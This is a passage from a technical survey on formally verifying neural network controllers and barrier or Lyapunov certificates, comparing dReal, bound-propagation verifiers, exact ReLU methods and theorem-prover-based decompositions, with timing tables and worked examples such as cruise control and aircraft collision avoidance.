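Wei and colleagues' experiments are the most detailed recent source. They trained a controller and a neural Lyapunov function V together for six systems, then used dReal to check that V is positive and that it decreases along trajectories despite a bounded disturbance. V had one to three hidden layers of 128 tanh neurons, and the controller always had one hidden layer. The tolerance was 10⁻⁶, and there were four trials in each case. The table shows the results for dReal on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory:

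| System | States | Hidden layers in V | V is positive | V decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 0.06 s | about 989 s, but two of four trials over 1 h |
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | 55 s | over 1 h |
| Pendulum | 2 | 3 | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Unicycle | 2 | 1 | 0.10 s | 3.8 s |
| Unicycle | 2 | 2 | 40 s | out of memory |
| Unicycle | 2 | 3 | over 1 h | out of memory |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1 | 33 s | about 107 s, but three of four trials over 1 h |
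| Third-order system | 3 | 2 | over 1 h | out of memory |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 1 | over 1 h | over 4 h |
| Flat quadrotor | 6 | 1 | over 1 h | over 6 h |
| Robot arm | 8 | 1 | over 1 h | over 12 h |

The positivity query contains no controller, plant or derivative, so it isolates the effect of depth. For the pendulum, adding a second hidden layer made this query about 900 times slower, even though there were still only two state variables. The decrease query on the one-layer function took thousands of times longer than the positivity query on the same function, even in the trials that finished.

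The effect of dimension is harder to isolate because the systems also differ in their equations, their regions and how steep V can be. Four state variables are not always too many for dReal. For the cart and pole, it confirmed in 0.17 seconds that a ball of radius 0.05 around the equilibrium lies inside the certified set. The positivity query for the same network ran for more than an hour, but that query has to cover almost all of the rest of the region, including states near the ball where V is close to zero.

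*Two-Stage Learning* reports dReal times for other pairs of neural controllers and neural Lyapunov functions. On systems with two state variables, the times ranged from 114 seconds for path tracking to 39,265 seconds (almost eleven hours) for a Van der Pol system, a factor of about 345. On a cart and pole with four state variables, dReal returned no answer.

*SCORE* (2026) tested linear systems with increasing numbers of state variables, with a time limit of ten minutes. Methods that combined neural Lyapunov functions with SMT solvers handled at most two state variables. Peruffo and colleagues had verified a linear system with eight, but they used a linear barrier. Since both studies used linear systems, the nonlinearity of the neural Lyapunov functions probably accounts for much of the difference.

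All three recent studies used SMT solvers as a baseline for their own methods, and may have tuned the solvers less carefully than an engineer who depended on them would. Lyapunov conditions are also harder to check than barrier conditions that apply only on a boundary, because they must hold throughout a region. The reported times are therefore a pessimistic guide to how quickly dReal can verify a barrier function.

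They also show little about how the controller's size affects solving time. Wei and colleagues varied the size of V but kept the controller at one hidden layer, with 32 ReLU neurons for the quadrotor and the robot arm. Vertovec and colleagues name network size as a bottleneck for SMT solvers, but they mean the size of the barrier network, since a control barrier function doesn't involve a fixed controller.

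One comparison suggests that a controller's steepness affects solving time. Wei and colleagues used Lyapunov functions of the same size, with the same limit on their slope, for the unicycle and the pendulum, but they limited the slope of the unicycle's controller to 3 and that of the pendulum's to 38. dReal took 3.8 seconds on the unicycle's decrease query and about 989 seconds on the pendulum's. However, the pendulum's region was also about nine times larger and its equations were different, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the controller.

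### What to try before abandoning the solver

The first step is to check whether the condition is false. A gradient search can test thousands of starting points in parallel and often finds a violation quickly. Li and colleagues run such a search before they attempt any proof.

The next step is to normalise the state variables so that their ranges are similar, which matters for solvers that always split the longest side of a box. If a cart's position has a range of 1,800 millimetres and its pole's angle has a range of 0.8 radians, such a solver would halve the position range twelve times, creating about 4,000 slices, before it split the angle once. Measuring the position in metres avoids this. A further improvement, which Li and colleagues generally prefer, is to split the variable with the largest product of the bound's slope and the box's width. Neither change affects the closed loop or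 the meaning of the proof.

The engineer can also divide the region into pieces and check them on separate processor cores. If every piece returns "unsat", the condition holds on the whole region. The gain is limited in high dimensions. 64 cores provide enough extra capacity to halve the width of every box three times with two state variables, but only once with six. Splitting still helps the engineer see which parts of the region are hard to check, because those pieces time out.

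If those pieces lie along the boundary, the engineer can add margin by moving the boundary, using an epsilon-barrier, or retraining the candidate. The engineer can also prove less. *Two-Stage Learning* points out that checking a thin band around one level of a Lyapunov function is enough to show that the set inside is invariant, even when checking the whole region is too slow. The band check doesn't prove that trajectories approach the equilibrium, but a safety claim may not need that.

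In basic branch and prune, δ only determines when the solver stops splitting boxes that it can't discard. A larger δ therefore ends failed proof attempts sooner, but it neither weakens a successful proof nor speeds it up. Starting with a large δ and reducing it only after false alarms avoids spending hours on a query that was unlikely to succeed.

Wei and colleagues warn against scaling a Lyapunov function down to speed up the solver, because with a fixed tolerance this only lowers the relative precision.

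The remaining option is to change the networks. For a neural certificate, the timings suggest removing a hidden layer before reducing the number of neurons per layer. Training can also make a network of the same size easier to verify. For a planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that including the verifier's bounds in the training loss made the model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Their verifier uses linear bounds, so the gain with dReal could differ.

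A smaller or smoother controller may also help, especially if the current one has large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel. But the engineer then has to test the new controller's performance.

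## Checking larger networks with bound propagation and exact ReLU methods

An engineer who wants to keep the networks unchanged can use a different verifier. Verifiers designed for neural networks compute tighter bounds than interval arithmetic does, and they run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can bound thousands of boxes at once. Barriers made of ReLU neurons can also be checked exactly, by listing the barrier's linear pieces and checking the system's motion on each one.

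### Linear bounds through a small network

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Take the network

N(x) = ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 2].

The true range of N is [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic puts the first term between 1 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, so it gives N the range [−1, 4].

With linear bounds, the first term is exactly x + 2, because its input is always positive. The input to the other neuron changes sign. On this interval, ReLU(x) lies below the line (2/3)(x + 1), which joins its two end points, and above the line ax for any slope a between 0 and 1. N subtracts this neuron, so the upper line gives a lower bound on N:

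N(x) ≥ x + 2 − (2/3)(x + 1) = x/3 + 4/3.

This is at least 1 on the whole interval. The lower line gives N(x) ≤ x + 2 − ax, which is at most 2 if a = 1 but can reach 4 if a = 0. With a = 1, the bounds match the true range exactly, because x stays in the formula until the last step, so its two occurrences can cancel. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can tune slopes like a by gradient descent, which is what the "alpha" in its name refers to.

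For deeper networks, Li and colleagues describe a procedure that works backwards from the output. To find a lower bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron by its lower line if its weight is positive, and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the weighted sums that feed these neurons. The result is a linear formula in the neurons one layer earlier.
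4. Repeat until only the state variables remain.
5. Find the smallest value of this linear formula on the box, which is always at a corner.

The lines in step 2 depend on the range of each neuron's input, which the verifier finds by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that neuron. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

The gain is larger for the pair of neurons from the previous section, tanh(3x) − tanh(3x − 0.1). Interval arithmetic needed 32 boxes to prove that the difference is positive on [0, 1], but with linear bounds, eight boxes of equal width are enough. If the shift is 0.01 rather than 0.1, 32 boxes are enough with linear bounds, compared with 512 for interval arithmetic. Halving the width of a box roughly halves the interval error but reduces the error of a linear bound to about a quarter.

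### Gradients, products and the plant

Besides the network's output, a verifier checking a barrier condition has to bound the barrier's gradient, the plant's equations and the product of the two. Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to these three.

The derivative of tanh, like tanh itself, lies between two lines, which gives linear bounds on each matrix in the product that forms the gradient. The method multiplies in one matrix at a time, starting from the last layer. Each step multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the state, so the results are not linear in the state.

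A technique called McCormick relaxation, from 1976, replaces them with linear bounds. Suppose p is at least p_L and q is at least q_L. Then (p − p_L)(q − q_L) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives

pq ≥ q_L p + p_L q − p_L q_L.

The upper limits p_U and q_U give another lower bound in the same way, pq ≥ q_U p + p_U q − p_U q_U. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound. Vertovec and colleagues weight them equally in all their experiments, although they note that tuning the weights could tighten the bound.

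For −x(1 − tanh²x) on [0, 2], interval arithmetic gave a lower bound of −2, while the true minimum is about −0.45. The equally weighted average, combined with a straight-line bound on 1 − tanh²x, gives about −1.1. Linear bounds therefore also lose accuracy on products, so the verifier still has to split the region.

The method replaces each nonlinear function in the plant model with its tangent at a point in the region and adds a guaranteed bound on the error. For example, on an interval of width 0.2, the tangent to sin θ at the centre is off by at most 0.005. If the plant model is itself a neural network, ordinary bound propagation gives the linear bounds directly.

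Adding these parts gives a linear upper bound on the Lie derivative over the region. If this bound is low enough at the region's corners, the condition holds throughout the region.

### Control barrier functions

The barriers that Vertovec and colleagues verify are control barrier functions, which don't assume a particular controller. They write the plant as x' = f(x) + g(x)u. In the sign convention used here, every state with B(x) ≤ 0 must have at least one admissible input u for which

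∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≤ −B(x).

B may rise inside the set, but with such inputs its distance below zero shrinks no faster than e^(−t), so B never reaches zero from inside. The left-hand side is linear in u, so if each input has a lower and an upper limit, there is always a best choice that sets each input to one of its limits. The verifier therefore only has to check finitely many combinations.

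The plant x' = x + u from the small example shows how this differs from verifying a controller. Suppose the input is at most 2 in size, and let B = x² − 1.999². At x = 1.999, the input −2 moves the state inwards at a speed of 0.001, and B satisfies the condition everywhere else in the set too, so B is a valid control barrier function for the plant. But the trained controller −2 tanh(2x) doesn't quite reach −2 at x = 1.999, so the state moves outwards at about 0.0003 and leaves the set.

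An engineer can still use such a barrier with a trained controller by adding a safety filter. The filter passes on the controller's command if it satisfies the condition, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. The proof then covers the filtered system, and the controller can be a network of any size because the query doesn't include it.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example of a valid barrier that failed dReal's check because of the steering law paired with it. The barrier was for an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, and the steering law was designed by hand. At the state dReal returned, that law pushed the aircraft towards the boundary, but another admissible input would have kept it safe.

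### Branch and bound on a GPU

If the linear bounds on a region are too loose to decide the condition, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part, a method called branch and bound. dReal's search is very similar, but it also uses the constraints to shrink boxes before splitting them. Li and colleagues mention Clip-and-Verify, an extension to alpha-beta-CROWN that does this too.

The two searches differ more in how many boxes they process at once. Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for many boxes in parallel. According to Li and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes simultaneously. With tighter bounds, it also needs fewer boxes.

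The verifier can split neurons as well as states. An unstable ReLU neuron, whose input may have either sign, gives two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and the neuron is exactly linear in each. Splitting helps only if the bounds use the sign assumed in each case. The "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to the multipliers that include these sign constraints in the bound. Splitting neurons does not divide the state space, which is useful when there are many state variables and few unstable neurons.

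Vertovec and colleagues split only the state space, and they use simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) instead of boxes. They argue that a barrier condition usually couples several variables, so splitting along a single axis is less effective. In their plots, the simplices are smallest where B or the margin of the condition is close to zero.

### Identical barriers in both tools

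Vertovec and colleagues ran their method and dReal on identically trained barrier networks with tanh neurons. The first four systems below have two state variables each, except for an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, which has three.

| Barrier's hidden layers | States | Input left open | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2 or 3 | no | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
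| 64, 64 | 2 or 3 | no | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 2 or 3 | no | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 2 or 3 | no | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 2 | yes | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result |
| 64, 64 (cart and pole) | 4 | yes | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no result |

Where both tools finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster. Some of that speedup comes from the GPU rather than the tighter bounds, although the card was only a GTX 1060 with 6 GB of memory.

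Dividing each system's time by its number of regions separates the effect of the network from that of the system. The barriers with two layers of 64 neurons took between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds per region, and the 128-256-128 barrier took about 16 milliseconds. The larger barrier has 16 times as many weights between its hidden layers, so the time per region seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of weights. It didn't need an unusual number of regions. The cart and pole had one of the smaller barriers but needed over a hundred times as many regions as any other system. Six examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that bound propagation helps much more with large barriers than with high-dimensional systems.

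All the networks in the table are barrier functions. None of the systems had a neural controller, since the first four follow fixed formulas and the last two leave the input open. The results therefore don't show how large a controller the method can handle.

For the cart and pole, the verifier checks only pole angles up to 30 degrees and a limited range of speeds, but the unsafe states are only those where the cart is more than 2 units from the centre. As printed, the conditions don't prevent the certified set from reaching the angle limit, where a trajectory could leave the checked region. Li and colleagues deal with this for barriers by choosing a box that contains the whole set. For Lyapunov functions, they add a check that the motion points inwards wherever the set meets the side of the box.

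### Closed loops that contain a neural controller

alpha-beta-CROWN accepts any function that the engineer can write as a graph of supported operations, including tanh, sine, multiplication and division. The engineer writes the plant, the controller and the barrier as one PyTorch program, and the verifier adds the operations that compute the gradient. It then bounds the Lie derivative of the whole closed loop as a single expression. For the line-following car, this means that the bounds can take account of the fact that the steering command and the direction of motion depend on the same angle.

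The verifier only searches boxes, but a barrier condition applies to a curved set or its boundary. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition to require that, at every state in the box, either B is positive or the Lie derivative is at most −αB, for some constant α > 0. The verifier can discard a smaller box as soon as its bounds prove one of the alternatives throughout it. Far outside the set, a rough bound is enough to prove that B is positive, so the controller's output doesn't matter.

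The engineer can write the boundary-only condition in the same way, requiring B < 0, B > 0 or a negative Lie derivative at each point. Only boxes that might touch the boundary then need a bound on the Lie derivative.

One of their worked examples is a Van der Pol oscillator with two state variables, where both the controller and the Lyapunov function V can be neural networks. The query covers only the states between two levels of V, which excludes the equilibrium, where the margin is zero. If V falls fast enough throughout this region, and the motion points inwards at the sides of the box, every trajectory that starts within the outer level eventually enters the inner one.

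Engineers who already have dReal scripts can try the verifier by changing one import line, because it includes an interface that copies dReal's commands. Li and colleagues write that the verifier can in principle handle many of the problems that dReal can, and on a much larger scale. Their tutorial explains how to verify a barrier together with a large controller, but it doesn't show how long this takes or compare running times for controllers of different sizes.

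Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analyze the plant and controller together. They point out that tools which bound the two separately scale better with network size but must translate between two kinds of bounds. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear bounds and puts them in the same graph as the controller, so a single search can tighten the bounds on the plant or split the controller's neurons, whichever is more useful. CLIPPER checks whether a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states over a fixed number of time steps. It doesn't prove that a set is invariant, so its guarantee ends with the last step.

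### Training networks that are easier to verify

Linear bounds have another advantage over dReal's answers, which is that software can differentiate them with respect to the network's weights. Certified training uses this to improve the bounds directly. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the training data is a set of boxes that together cover the region:

1. Compute a guaranteed bound on the condition over each box.
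2. Add up the amounts by which the bounds fall short of proving the condition.
3. Adjust the weights of the controller and the certificate to reduce this total.
4. Split the boxes where training fails to improve the bound enough, and continue.

They also keep a penalty for ordinary counterexamples.

The condition may hold at every state in a box even though the verifier's bound falls short by, say, 0.2. Counterexample-guided training then has no counterexample to learn from in that box. Certified training counts the 0.2 as a loss and changes the weights until the verifier can prove the condition. This discourages large weights that cancel each other, since they loosen the bounds without affecting the output much. This effect probably explains why the planar quadrotor model in the previous section was five times faster to verify after certified training.

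The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues, described earlier, applies the same idea to barriers. An engineer who has to verify an existing controller without changing it can't apply the idea to the controller, but can still train the barrier this way.

### Listing the pieces of a ReLU barrier

A ReLU barrier is linear on each piece, so its gradient there is constant and needs no bounds. The difficulty is at the corners between pieces, where the gradient doesn't exist.

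Zhang and colleagues show that ignoring the corners can certify an unsafe set. Take the barrier B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, which a network with four ReLU neurons can represent exactly. The set B ≤ 0 is a diamond. Let the plant be

x₁' = x₁ + u and x₂' = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on the input u. On each side of the diamond, a large enough input in the right direction pushes the state inwards. But at the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, x₂ is growing at a rate of 5, and the input acts only on x₁. No input can keep the state inside.

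Their method therefore checks each piece the boundary crosses and every combination of pieces that meet there. They compared its running time with dReal's on the Darboux system, which has two state variables. With 20 neurons in one hidden layer, dReal took 0.36 seconds and the exact method took 0.43. With 64 neurons, the exact method took 2 seconds and dReal was still running after three hours. With 1,024 neurons, the exact method took 108 seconds, nearly all of it spent listing the pieces.

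The boundary crosses only a small fraction of a network's pieces, and the number it crosses depends heavily on the number of state variables. For a barrier with two layers of 64 neurons, the boundary crossed 102 pieces in the Darboux system, and the check took 32 seconds. In the three-state aircraft problem, the boundary of a barrier of the same size crossed 6,545 pieces, and the check took more than three hours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of state variables matters more than any other factor.

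### A simpler exact condition for a fixed controller

If the controller is fixed, the corners need no separate treatment. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (from the AAAI conference in 2026) proves that a set is invariant exactly when

w · f(x) ≤ 0

at every boundary point of every piece that the boundary properly crosses, where w is the gradient of B on that piece. The points where pieces meet belong to all of those pieces, so the condition covers them automatically. When n pieces meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to check up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, while this condition requires at most n checks.

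The inequality doesn't have to be strict. The earlier counterexample, B = x³, relied on the barrier being flat at the boundary, and a linear piece can't be flat where it crosses zero. So even the interval between the two equilibria of the small example, at about ±1.9987, satisfies the condition, although no strict barrier can certify it. A numerical solver would still have trouble confirming this, because the margin is exactly zero.

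The algorithm finds a first piece on the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment between a point inside the set and a point outside it. For each face of that piece, it solves a linear program to check whether the boundary continues through the face into a neighbouring piece. It repeats this check for each new piece until it finds no more. The search finds every piece only if the boundary is connected.

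On each piece of a nonlinear system, an optimizer looks for a state that violates the condition. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. These are some of the results:

| States | Barrier's hidden layers | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | valid | 3.9 s |
| 2 | 96, 96 | not valid | 774 s |
| 3 | 32 | valid | 5.3 s |
| 3 | 96, 96 | valid | 19,686 s |
| 4 (linear system) | 16 | valid | 9.6 s |
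| 4 (linear system) | 48 | valid | 9,993 s |
| 6 | 8, 8 | valid | 348 s |
| 6 | 20 | valid | 19,842 s |

The method settled all 24 cases in the study, finding 17 barriers valid and seven invalid. The 2023 method confirmed only five, all for the two-state system, and those results depend on its optimizer having found the true optimum each time. The new method took more than five hours to check a barrier with just 20 neurons and six state variables.

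Exact enumeration simplifies the barrier but not the controller, so if the closed loop contained a tanh network, the query for every piece would still include the network's full formula.

### Mixed-integer encodings

Another exact approach to ReLU networks gives each undecided neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input y lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output z satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua and z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

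With a = 1 these inequalities force z = y, and with a = 0 they force z = 0. The whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. The plant must also be linear, or the engineer must enclose it between piecewise linear bounds.

The solver first lets the binary variable *a* take any value between 0 and 1. The four inequalities then allow exactly the triangle between the ReLU curve and the line joining its end points, which is the upper line that bound propagation uses. If this is too loose, the solver splits on *a*, that is, on whether the neuron is on or off. Akinwande and colleagues note that the two strategies are similar, but that mixed-integer encodings don't scale to large networks, whereas the verifiers that do scale compute their bounds in parallel on GPUs. This exact encoding doesn't work for tanh controllers.

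### Systems that preserve order

All of these methods still need more computation as the number of state variables grows. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* removes this growth for a special class of systems, and proves safety for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 seconds.

The systems have to be monotone and run in discrete time. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. The unsafe set also has to be upper-closed, meaning that raising a variable in an unsafe state can't make the state safe. For example, the set of states that exceed a traffic density limit is upper-closed.

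Suppose a quantity halves at each step and then increases by 3, and values above 8 are unsafe. A value of 8 becomes 7. Smaller starting values lead to smaller next values, so this one calculation proves that the interval from 0 to 8 is invariant. The same reasoning works for boxes of any dimension. If the barrier also increases with every variable, its highest value after one step comes from the box's upper corner. The method therefore evaluates the system at only the lowest and highest of each box's 2ⁿ corners, where n is the number of dimensions.

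When a few large boxes are too coarse, the method can use a barrier that spans K consecutive steps instead of splitting the boxes further. In all the reported high-dimensional runs, the number of simulator queries was n + 1 + 3K for n state variables. This count grows only linearly, but K can be large, ranging from 2 for the oscillators to 50,000 for a traffic network with 1,000 state variables. In a two-variable traffic example with K fixed at 1, the method needed 103,000 boxes.

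The paper compares the monotone method with Fossil 2.0 on a population model. Fossil found a certificate in 47.5 seconds with two state variables but found none within 12 hours with three. The monotone method took 10 seconds with 100 state variables.

For the oscillators, the method trained a controller network together with the barrier. Both networks have a special structure that makes them monotone, so the method doesn't apply to an ordinary, already trained controller. It also requires a monotone closed loop and an upper-closed unsafe set, and many control problems don't have both. In the line-following car, a larger distance error makes the controller turn harder and reduces the angle at the next step, so the closed loop isn't monotone. The car's unsafe set isn't upper-closed either, because the car is unsafe at a distance of −6 but safe at 0. The paper points out that any system can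 be embedded in a larger monotone one, but its experiments all use systems that are already monotone.

### What the different verdicts mean

alpha-beta-CROWN returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Verified" corresponds to dReal's "unsat" and means that the condition holds at every state in the region. It applies to the condition as the engineer typed it, which may already include a tolerance. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the query allows V at the next step to be as large as 0.9V + 0.000001. This proves that V eventually falls to about 0.00001, but not that it keeps falling to zero.

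"Falsified" means the verifier has found a state where the condition fails. This refutes the candidate barrier but doesn't show the system is unsafe. dReal's "delta-sat" is weaker, because the state it returns may only come close to violating the condition. The AAAI 2026 method declares a barrier invalid only if the optimizer has found a violation, and treats the case as inconclusive if dReal returns "delta-sat" for any piece.

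"Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time. It gives less information than "delta-sat", which at least identifies a place where the margin is smaller than the tolerance. For the boundary at about ±1.9987, where the margin is exactly zero, dReal stops at its tolerance and returns "delta-sat". Branch and bound without a tolerance would keep splitting the boxes around the boundary until its time limit and return "unknown". It would also return "unknown" for a valid barrier with a comfortable margin if the network were too large or the state space had too many dimensions.

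A search by gradient descent will almost never land exactly on B = 0, so it can rarely falsify a condition that applies only on the boundary. Widening the boundary to a band lets the search find violations, but some may be false alarms, like the state x = 2 for the valid boundary at ±1.998. The verifier would then correctly report that the condition on the band is false, and the engineer would still have to check whether the barrier itself had failed.

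## Dividing the proof into smaller parts

A verifier may run out of time on a barrier condition because the query is too large. For a neural controller, the query combines the plant's equations, the network and the gradient of the barrier. An engineer can often avoid this combined query by checking the network against a rule already known to keep the plant safe. Other options are to cover the task with several smaller certificates or to replace the network with a polynomial.

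### A rule that replaces the plant

Suppose the controller in the small example, x' = x + u, reads the state every 0.1 time units and holds its input constant in between. Solving the differential equation gives the state at the next reading as

1.105x + 0.105u,

and the state moves towards this value without turning back. So if x is between −1.5 and 1.5 and the input satisfies

−1.5 ≤ 1.105x + 0.105u ≤ 1.5,

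the state stays in the interval until the next reading, when the same argument applies. Any controller that obeys this rule throughout the interval is safe for all time. To check the network −2 tanh(2x), a verifier only has to show that its output satisfies these linear inequalities. It does, because the next state is never further than about 1.45 from zero. The query contains no differential equation and no barrier.

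Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE:

1. The engineer writes a control envelope, which is a program that lists the inputs allowed in each state but leaves the choice among them open.
2. The engineer proves in differential dynamic logic, with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X, that the plant stays safe whichever allowed inputs the controller picks. The proof needs an invariant.
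3. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the new input. If an input satisfies the formula, the envelope allows it.
4. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state where the network's output violates the formula.

If no such state exists, the closed loop with the network has the same unlimited-time guarantee as the envelope. The theorem covers networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons, but N³V, the tool that implements the method, accepts only ReLU networks.

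Sirman and colleagues' antibiotic dosing proof has the same structure, with Rocq as the theorem prover and Marabou as the network verifier. Marabou requires linear conditions, so they rewrote the rule to be linear in the dose and replaced two exponentials with rounded bounds.

Rules for vehicles are harder to make linear, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In the cruise-control example of Teuber and colleagues, one car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap between them is p, which changes at rate v (negative when the gap is closing), and v changes at rate a (positive when the rear car brakes). The rear car can brake at up to B, and its controller runs at least every T seconds. The invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², so the gap is never shorter than the braking distance.

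The rule always allows full braking. Any other choice of a must leave enough room to brake one cycle later:

2B(p + vT + aT²/2) > (v + aT)².

A further condition rules out a collision within the cycle. In the experiment, B = 100 and T = 0.1, so a car at p = 5 that is closing at 25 needs a gap of 3.1 to stop. If it coasts for one cycle, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and a crash is unavoidable. The rule therefore forbids coasting and requires a to be above about 21.6.

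A network can break such a rule and still be safe in practice. If the controller ran every 0.01 seconds, coasting for one cycle from this state would be harmless, but a rule written for T = 0.1 would still forbid it. The rule also applies at every state in the invariant, including those the car never reaches under the network's control.

### Reducing polynomial conditions to linear ones

Verifiers built for neural networks mostly accept linear conditions with a simple logical structure. The cruise-control rule contains squares and products, joined by several layers of "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues' algorithm Mosaic reduces such a rule to queries that an existing verifier can answer:

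1. Enclose each nonlinear expression between piecewise linear bounds.
2. Divide the network's input space into regions with flat sides, so that a single list of linear conditions describes the unsafe outputs for each region.
3. Run the linear verifier on each region. It returns all the parts of the region where the output might be unsafe. On each of these parts, a ReLU network is a single linear function.
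4. Substitute that linear function into the original polynomial rule, and use the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the part contains a real violation.

The last step removes the false alarms that the first step introduces. Its queries have no more unknowns than the network has inputs (two for cruise control), regardless of the number of neurons. For ReLU networks, Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists.

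The second step keeps the number of queries manageable. In one of the collision-avoidance problems below, the linear conditions could combine in up to 39 trillion ways. Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries because it visits each input region once and collects all of that region's unsafe outputs.

With M conditions, N neurons and I inputs, the worst-case running time is on the order of

2^(M + N + 2^I).

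Adding a neuron doubles this bound, while adding an input doubles the term 2^I in its exponent. The method therefore suits large networks with few inputs better than small networks with many inputs.

### Cruise control, and the same query in dReal

N³V took 47 seconds to check a cruise-control network with two layers of 64 ReLU neurons. A network with four such layers took 87 seconds and was unsafe. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions, some of which caused crashes in simulation.

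Teuber and colleagues then retrained the larger network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions where N³V had found violations. After two rounds, the network obeyed the rule everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where an emergency-braking backup would have to take over. Proving this took 124 seconds.

They also gave the network queries for both versions of the larger network to general-purpose solvers:

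| Solver | Unsafe network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| N³V | violation found in 87 s | proved in 124 s |
| dReal | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
| cvc5 | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
| MathSAT | no answer in 12 h | no answer in 12 h |
| Z3 | "unknown" after 510 s | "unknown" after 1,793 s |
| Z3++ | "unknown" after 2,550 s | "unknown" after 2,269 s |
| Mathematica | out of memory | out of memory |

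These solvers received the query after the proof was divided, when it had only two state variables and no longer included the plant or the barrier. Dividing the proof was therefore not enough to make dReal fast on a 256-neuron network. Fast verification also required a verifier that exploits the network's structure.

dReal did much better on Tuncali and colleagues' 1,000-neuron steering network, which had one hidden layer to the cruise-control network's four. The activation functions and the formulas differ too, so depth is a likely explanation but not a proven one.

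### Collision avoidance

The largest networks in the study give vertical advice to pilots, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Each previous piece of advice has its own network, with six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the invariant from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues. They considered only intruding aircraft in level flight and left out the advice "clear of conflict".

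N³V proved that two of the eight networks satisfy the rule, in 0.28 and 0.35 hours. One of these proofs needed the final SMT step because the linear bounds alone gave false alarms. The other six networks were unsafe. Listing all the violations took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, although the first always appeared within an hour and a half. In one case, a network changed the advice from climb to descend, and the two aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. Because the system switches between the networks as its advice changes, proofs for two of the eight don't establish that the whole system is safe.

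Testing can miss failures like these. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures occur only after particular sequences of gusts that random simulation almost never produces.

### What the engineer has to supply

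The rule for cruise control is short because the car in front never brakes. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) allows the other car to brake or accelerate at any time within its limits. Prebet and his colleagues had to work out where both cars would stop in the worst case, correct for the distance covered before the next control decision, and then prove that a simpler version of the rule was equivalent under stated assumptions. Nearly all the effort is in writing the model and the proofs, and the slowest of the eight KeYmaera X proofs ran for 105 seconds.

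The second network had only two layers of 16 neurons, but its inputs described up to five cars. Checking it took 1.9 hours and produced 11,059 regions with violations, although the network had not crashed in 1,000 simulated runs. The cruise-control network had eight times as many neurons but took 87 seconds to check. This fits the worst-case formula, in which extra inputs increase checking time far more than extra neurons do, though the highway rule is also more complicated.

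The method is more attractive than a direct barrier query when the physics is well understood and the network is deep. The engineer can also reuse the envelope for every later version of the network. If nobody knows a good envelope for the plant, fitting a barrier to simulations may be easier.

### Chaining certificates

A single certificate can also fail because the region it has to cover is too large. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) covers such a region in stages. In the paper's example, a spacecraft must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer. The system has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, and the controller acts at discrete time steps.

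Their certificate V proves both that the spacecraft arrives and that it stays safe on the way. For some α > β and ε > 0, it satisfies three conditions:

- V ≤ β at every starting state.
- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, one time step lowers V by at least ε.
- V ≥ α at every unsafe state.

V never rises above β before the spacecraft reaches the goal, so the spacecraft never reaches an unsafe state. V also has a lower bound, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal.

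With discrete time steps, the verifier compares V at two successive states, so it doesn't need the gradient of V. The plant model is linear, and the controller and certificate are ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear. Marabou can therefore check the conditions once the speed limit is approximated linearly. The controller has two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two layers of 30.

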